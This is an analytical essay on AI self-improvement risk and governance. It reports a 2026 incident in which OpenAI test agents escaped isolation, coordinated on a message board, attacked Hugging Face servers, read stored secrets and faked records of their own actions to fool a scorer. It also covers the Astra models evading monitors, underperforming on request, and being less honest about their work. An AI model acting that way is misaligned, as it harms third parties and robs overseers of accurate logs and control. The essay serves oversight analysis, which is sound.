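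Researchers expect visibility to be a problem. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for their own use. In 12 interviews the researcher mentioned that releasing such a model would help competitors, and in ten that a company would rather spend its limited computing power on its own research. The need for revenue came up in ten interviews as a reason to release models, and one startup founder said that companies have to show growth because they need to raise another $20 billion every year.

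Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and most described a similar path on which assistants slowly turn into autonomous developers. Their predictions diverged after that point, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the companies. They also split over whether regulators should set red lines, limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. Almost all favoured more transparency, which is also the most important requirement for correcting errors as they appear.

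These numbers are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found through personal contacts and others they chose because they had published on self-improvement. The interviews took place before the incidents of 2026, which gave the first substantial evidence of how quickly companies notice and correct such failures.

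### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities, and it intended the test environment to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on those models escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories.

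Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. On 20 July its investigators found credentials matching the ones stolen from Hugging Face, realised that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced this a day later.

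OpenAI then let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

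The agents were trying to pass a test that unintentionally included tasks nobody could solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers without doing the tasks. However, they wrongly inferred that the automatic scorer would check how they had got the answers, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

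Some agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked output, although all the examples were small and easy to spot. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the findings, adds that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to deceive the scorer and rarely people. That is somewhat reassuring, but people who correct errors by reading logs need those logs to be accurate, whoever the false entries are meant for.

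OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It also found that its own training had encouraged the behaviour. The combination may have been rare, but OpenAI had been strengthening one part of it without noticing. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. During one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the attack, agents probed their surroundings for such openings more and more often.

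In one respect the incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A plan written in 2025 would probably not have covered a message board that agents invented because some of their test questions had no answer. But a general measure, such as stronger isolation or a rule that staff stop any run in which agents break out, might have helped even if nobody had predicted the details.

### Did anyone see it coming?

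OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents knocked out an internal service, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack.

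So OpenAI's monitoring had worked, at least in part, well before the attack on Hugging Face. The weak point was deciding how to respond. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise in early July how significant the communication between agents was. It concedes that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

It also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the staff who received the June alert, two weeks before the breach, let the run continue. Better detection only helps if the people on duty know which signs require them to stop a run. This is a modest argument for an explicit strategy, because a company can choose those signs in advance without knowing exactly how its agents will misbehave.

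The failure was survivable. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The damage stayed limited partly because the agents were seeking something of little value to anyone else, but a hostile group could have used the same access for theft or sabotage.

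The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). There is no evidence that they used those credentials to stop the tool from detecting their activity, but an agent that could do so would remove the detection that correction depends on. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

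### How long other failures stayed hidden

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents fairly quickly by 2026 standards. The table compares it with three other cases in which AI agents reached outside systems or a company took months to confirm an incident from a test.

| Case | When it happened | When others learned of it, or the developer confirmed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI identified its own agents on 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
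| Medicare portal | 18 June | The government heard on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's test | May | Google confirmed it in September | 3 to 5 months |

These gaps measure different things, so we cannot use them to rank the companies. The first ends when the developer recognised its own agents, while the others end when somebody outside heard about the incident or the company confirmed it. A developer may know about an incident for weeks before it tells anyone. Both delays matter, since a developer cannot fix a fault it has not noticed, and an organisation will not know to change stolen passwords until somebody tells it about the theft.

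A delay of 84 days might be tolerable if models changed slowly. But if progress were ten times as fast as now, as in the projection described earlier, 84 days would bring more than two years of progress at today's pace, and investigators would be studying a system several generations out of date.

More cases came to light after July. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had broken into real systems during testing. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had since found a fourth case of a model accessing an outside system without permission. Correction may have been working as it should, with one public failure leading other companies to search their own records. But those companies had also missed, or had not disclosed, failures from months before.

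The known cases are probably a small part of the total. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. These are not necessarily break-ins, and many may turn out to be trivial, but somebody has to sort through them to find out.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but had made only 27 public. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control does not always mean a successful attack. If the figures are right, outsiders could learn from only about a third of the failures.

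OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). That is a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it fits poorly with OpenAI's account of the July attack as an outlier. Although the exact sequence of events was certainly unusual, it was apparently not unusual for agents to enter systems without authorisation.

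### What the companies fixed, and what happened next

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 19 and 20 July and had shut down all training and use of the model most responsible by 25 July. Four days later it found and shut down one more copy from the same family. It then described longer-term changes in four areas:

- **Isolation.** OpenAI is cutting research systems off from the internet more strictly and adding independent barriers, so that no single flaw is enough for an agent to get out.
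- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors now read models' written reasoning during training and testing as well as in internal coding work. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something concerning.
- **Training.** The company is adding examples of unsafe behaviour to its training data and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run.
- **Response.** A new procedure will specify which behaviour staff must report, who owns the response and who may stop the work. Teams that cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert should pause the activity.

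The last of these is structured much like an explicit strategy, with triggers, named roles and set actions. OpenAI wrote it after the failure, which is how advocates of correction say good rules develop.

The repairs had mixed success in preventing recurrences. After the first repair in early July, the tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents got back on the internet through a different flaw. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI had fixed the fault it knew about, but the agents kept searching for faults.

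OpenAI had strengthened its defences by 20 September, but California alleges that an agent got out of its test environment that day during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The response was much better than in June, when staff traced an alert to the agents and decided to let them carry on. But two hours is much longer than OpenAI's own 30-minute standard, and in July agents needed only a few hours to organise a group of more than 50.

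Outsiders have not yet established whether the repairs deal with the causes. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, so they did not examine the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They had six days on site and, because the transcripts were so long, relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since argued for deeper inquiries, which would check whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would reliably remove the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

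In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. According to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Outsiders still have far more access than they had before July, and the programme would probably not exist without the attack. Aviation's system of independent investigators also grew out of accidents, but airlines did not choose which flights the investigators could examine.

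### Could each repair make the next failure worse?

Everything so far assumes that a successful repair is good news. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, question this with an example about a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is a few feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her to climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a broken ankle into a death. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

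1. A serious safety failure will happen. (They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues, who are philosophers, know how implausible this sounds and present it as a puzzle about which premise to give up. They do not object to antivirals or aircraft maintenance checklists, because these don't help create something more dangerous. Repairs to AI often do, because developers fix faults so they can keep building.

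The events of July are a small illustration. Agents had damaged an internal service, which was a cheap failure that hurt nobody outside the company. OpenAI patched the service and resumed testing within two days, and the next failure reached another company's servers. Had the patch been impossible, the tests would have stayed off and the attack might not have happened. (Neither failure came anywhere near 10,000 deaths, so this illustrates the third premise without confirming the argument.)

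The first premise is the obvious one to reject. Suppose a failure that kills 10,000 people is certain without repairs, while repairs delay any failure until AI could kill a million people but reduce the chance of failure to 0.5%. The expected number of deaths then falls from 10,000 to 5,000, so the repairs are worth making. But this depends on how bad the later failure could be. If it could kill all eight billion people, its chance would have to be below one in 800,000 for the expected number of deaths to be less than 10,000.

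Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can get this good. Safety measures depend on fallible programmers, regulators and switches, and must work very precisely, while a powerful system can do enormous harm without any precision. They think using AI to improve the safeguards does not remove the problem. If the power to protect and the power to harm grow together, the power to harm will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later that happens, the more damage it does. These are good reasons to expect near-perfect safety to be difficult, but they do not show that failure is close to certain, as the argument requires.

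The sum above also counts only the first failure, which is misleading because AI development might continue after 10,000 deaths. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this with the example of a terrorist who will attack a village, then a town, then a city. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but it is still clearly right. They accept this but reply that AI failures don't follow a fixed sequence. An early failure might frighten people into preventing later ones, and a safe record might attract investment that brings disaster sooner.

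That reply gives some support to the advocates of correction, whose case rests on people learning from early failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, so looking at many climbs changes nothing. This is unconvincing because what people learn from one climb can change the next. OpenAI learned a great deal from what its agents did in July, which killed no one. A better objection is that lessons spread only as fast as people and organisations can apply them. The two-hour delay in September is an example, if California is right about it.

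The argument therefore counts only against repairs whose main effect is to let a developer resume at full speed, as competition between companies encourages it to do. A repair is more defensible if the developer stays stopped until it understands why the failure happened, or if the repair also limits the damage from the next failure. Cappelen and colleagues allow for the second possibility. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down, so climbing with them could be a good idea even if she gets higher. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is to limit how many people and systems a new model can reach until the developer has seen how it behaves.

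## How GPT-6 Astra was released in stages

In a staged deployment, developers widen access to a new model step by step and make each step conditional on tests or safeguards. OpenAI made the practice well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions, with about 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August. The full version, with 1.5 billion weights, came out in November, when OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

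A slow release lets the developer learn from a few users before many people can do harm. It also gives others time to prepare, for example by building tools that detect machine-written text. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw access if something goes wrong. OpenAI gave up that option with GPT-2 by publishing the weights, which anyone could copy. It also did not fully control the timetable, because two computer scientists published their own replica of the largest version in August. OpenAI has kept Astra's weights private, so it can still cut off a customer or switch off a feature.

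### From first warning to release in four weeks

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training.

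Acting on a doubt was sensible because confirming it took more than three weeks, but it also delayed work and required extra computing power. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. It estimated that monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered.

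OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

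OpenAI argued that its safeguards were good enough for release anyway. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. It is not an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other programs that look for misuse after the model fails to refuse.

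OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. It gave Astra and Sol the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI began giving Astra to selected customers on 3 September. OpenAI released Astra's strongest cyber functions more slowly than the model as a whole. A small group of testers received those functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. For everyone else, OpenAI deliberately set strict safeguards and warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

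On 5 November, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers early access to a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, which was built to find and exploit software flaws. This gave defenders a head start before wider access, planned for the following weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. The model also helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. A few weeks may be enough to fix a browser that updates itself, but many machines running Linux will stay exposed for longer.

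### From a measured capability to a required safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what the company must do in response to a model's test results. OpenAI starts by describing how a capability could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It then sets thresholds and looks for tests that would show when a model has reached them. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. The table summarises the rules for two of the three categories in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

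| Category and level | When a model reaches it | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | It automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Secure the model; guard against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | It finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
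| Self-improvement, High | It helps as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher would have in 2024 | Secure the model |
| Self-improvement, Critical | It fully automates AI research | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra in August. This is consistent with the April 2025 wording if the new security requirements count as the missing standard for Critical models. But OpenAI wrote those requirements when it already had a Critical model, and it also judged whether its own work met them. The framework specified when OpenAI should act, but OpenAI had to decide under pressure what measures would be enough.

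The rules for self-improvement are weaker where they matter most for RSI. At the High level, the table requires only security, although a model that speeds up research does so mainly through internal use. A model that is also High in cybersecurity, as Astra is, needs safeguards against misalignment for that reason. OpenAI's two signs of the Critical level are a superhuman research agent and a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited for three months of such progress, it would already have made 15 months' worth at the 2024 pace. The rule would be of much use only if the company recognised the superhuman agent before then.

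### The users inside the company

Staging a release makes most sense when the danger grows with the number of outside users. In recursive self-improvement, the most important users are the developer's own researchers, who may have a model for weeks or months before any release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If progress became as fast as Chan and colleagues project, a developer could build a successor in that time, before outsiders had seen the first model.

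Staff may also use a more dangerous version than customers do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with any request, as one example. An internal model may be able to read and change the company's code and launch training runs.

Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). By November, the company was describing three stages of research, internal deployment and external deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), also from OpenAI, requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. These checks are an improvement on controlling only the public release, but once a model is cleared for internal use, OpenAI's staff may use it to build the next one, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

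Internal use can also reveal dangers earlier tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added safeguards and then restored limited access. Staged deployment worked as intended in this case, and OpenAI takes the case as an argument for it. The case also shows that passing the tests before internal use had not been good evidence of how the model would behave.

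### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper compare rules on advanced AI from the European Union, California, New York and a proposed US federal law. They find three gaps in how the rules deal with internal use.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to assess the risks of using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". A model can go from an experiment to a tool every researcher relies on without anyone having to declare it deployed. The federal proposal forbids deployment that breaks its rules, but counts a model as deployed only once it leaves the developer's custody.

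Both state laws require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and each company decides which changes to a model it must report sooner. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, even though the company considered each change too small to report. The EU's code of practice for AI developers comes closer to solving this because it requires a new assessment after a material change in capability, though the developer still judges whether a change is material.

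Outside users complain about a public model, competitors test it and journalists write about it, but a model that never leaves the company produces none of these signals. Under the federal proposal, officials could demand a model's code and weights, but they would first need to know the model existed. New York requires developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the models they use internally. California and New York also require companies to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Officials may therefore learn of an accident without having seen what led to it.

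For comparison, Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and to drug companies, which must submit their trial plans before testing. Similar access would help with RSI because regulators could see a model during the weeks it spends building its successor, but they would need to know what result should make them stop it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for the California and EU rules, has a similar gap. OpenAI applies its risk processes to externally deployed models, but applies them to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that those models circumvent oversight.

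### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new model was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which includes the interview, thezvi welcomed the decision and OpenAI's openness about it.

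The last check before release worked here, because tests found a problem and the company gave up a product. But the *Journal* also reported that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training and future GPT-6 models. A base model is what a developer has before the later training that shapes its behaviour. Reusing it is reasonable if the dishonesty came from the later training, but much less reassuring if it came from the base model. OpenAI would need to know which before continuing.

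The decision affected customers immediately, but work on the next generation could continue. For RSI, the more important question is what a developer must establish before continuing that work.

### Moving the gate ahead of training

On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score.) Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

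Safety cases come from other dangerous industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The operator of a chemical plant might argue that a tank will not burst even if a valve jams, and support the claim with tests of the valve and its backup. Applying the method before an AI model exists has some precedent in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to train and otherwise develop, as well as to deploy.

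Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training team must make its case at three levels. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them in detail:

- **Alignment.** Staff and AI agents check the training tasks and scoring for faults that would reward cheating. They also look for signs that the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
- **Containment.** The team keeps trying to break the barriers around the model, and stores records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
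- **Monitoring.** Monitors must catch the known kinds of misbehaviour, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The reviewers are a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that undermines the case, the company should be ready to pause every affected run.

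These guidelines come closer to an explicit strategy than the earlier frameworks did, because they name the people who decide and the events that stop a run, but some details need work. In the escape of 20 September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitor raised it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An automatic stop that triggers only if nobody acknowledges the alert would therefore probably not have shortened the two-hour delay that California alleges.

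thezvi also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. This would be a cheap improvement, since a blocked attempt shows what the model would do behind a weaker barrier. He does not think the complete list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI itself calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

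### What the evidence cannot yet support

A safety case for training has to predict the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet, and the two Astra models show how difficult this is. OpenAI called the first its most aligned model to date, but the next one was worse at honesty and at staying within its permissions. Even with people directing the work, good results for one model were poor evidence about its successor.

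The evidence for monitoring is weaker still, because Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written chain of thought. The OpenAI overview reports that Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra succeeded when testers told it to do badly on an evaluation without getting caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

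OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which people told Astra to hide. Without such instructions, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no sign of secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. This is good evidence that Astra does not usually try to evade its monitors, but a safety case also has to cover a model that does try, and the adversarial tests are the relevant ones for that.

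Astra's design may explain part of the decline. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used a more efficient method called recurrent depth, in which some of the model's reasoning is not in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected that the first news report had caused undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the method. Gizmodo notes that in 2025 Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

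The decline in monitorability also matters because OpenAI's safeguards may fail together. Suppose alignment, containment and monitoring each fail in one training run out of ten. All three would fail together in one run out of a thousand if the failures are independent, but in one out of ten if they always coincide. Astra is better than Sol at both breaking into protected systems and hiding its reasoning, so the same advance can weaken containment and monitoring at once. OpenAI would have to show how far the failures are independent before it could calculate the combined protection from its safeguards, and nobody has published a good way to measure this.

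Outsiders may supply some of the missing evidence through OpenAI's pilot programme. In thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research lists four claims that it will test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

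These are much more specific than a general assurance of safety, and a negative finding on any of them would damage OpenAI's case. The fourth already looks doubtful given OpenAI's own tests. Apollo plans to have a team of six work for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI is not allowed to request redactions just because it dislikes a finding.

The dissent reports and vetoes also depend on executives listening when someone objects. Months before the July attack, two employees warned OpenAI's executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives ignored the warning, according to Frenkel, Volz and Freedman in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had raised concerns about designs that could make models harder to understand. Mint's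 *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that their warnings were the reason. The researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, the firings might reasonably make colleagues hesitate when asked to write a dissent report.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, thinks the main problem is the culture. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his argument that the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He also argues that AI companies should have redundant protections, as a nuclear plant does. A veto could slow the rush, but the executives who hold it work for the company that wants the model, and OpenAI could weaken the rule if a competitor were about to overtake it.

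## Anthropic's promise to pause and the pressure of competition

Anthropic has already weakened a safety rule because of its competitors. In September 2023 it promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one that depends on what other companies do. The change matters for recursive self-improvement because pausing is the simplest thing a developer can do about a model it doesn't understand.

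### The original promise

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to add much risk. Level 3 covered models that would make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic put off defining Level 4, but guessed it might include models that could greatly speed up a malicious group's AI research.

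The company would test its models for the next level's abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as extra processing power. The tests were meant to trigger early, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model triggered them before the next level's security measures were ready, staff had to stop training it until they either showed that the test had been too cautious or put the missing measures in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, they had to lock down its weights at once and consider deleting them.

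Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it might loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but ordinary competition did not count as one. In a footnote, it explained that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

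In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025 edition) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the commitment depended on the board's willingness to keep it, because the board could rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to help oversee the company.

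### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

An appendix about competitors still commits Anthropic to delay in some cases. The duty applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. But the duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic judges the lead itself, and it does not say how many weeks or months would be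 significant.

The company must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, and its own safeguards are worse. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but may carry on in the meantime.

"Highly capable" roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In August, Anthropic thought AI had not yet sped up its work by that much, so by its own assessment the duty to delay had not begun. Anthropic (2026) explains in its record of changes to the policy that it added a sentence in April to confirm that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. That freedom is useful, but any company has it even without a written policy.

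### Why Anthropic changed it, and what critics say

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

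In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such a study ends, stronger models are available.
- It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but governments had moved slowly and had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
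- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for the higher levels. RAND had concluded that nobody could yet secure a model's weights against the most capable states, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That seems right, because when a company openly retreats from a commitment, outsiders at least know what they can no longer rely on.

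GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, mentions another justification. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. This is a serious fault in any rule that has a company both measure the danger and pay for the response. However, Anthropic could have dealt with it and kept the pause by having someone else do the measuring.

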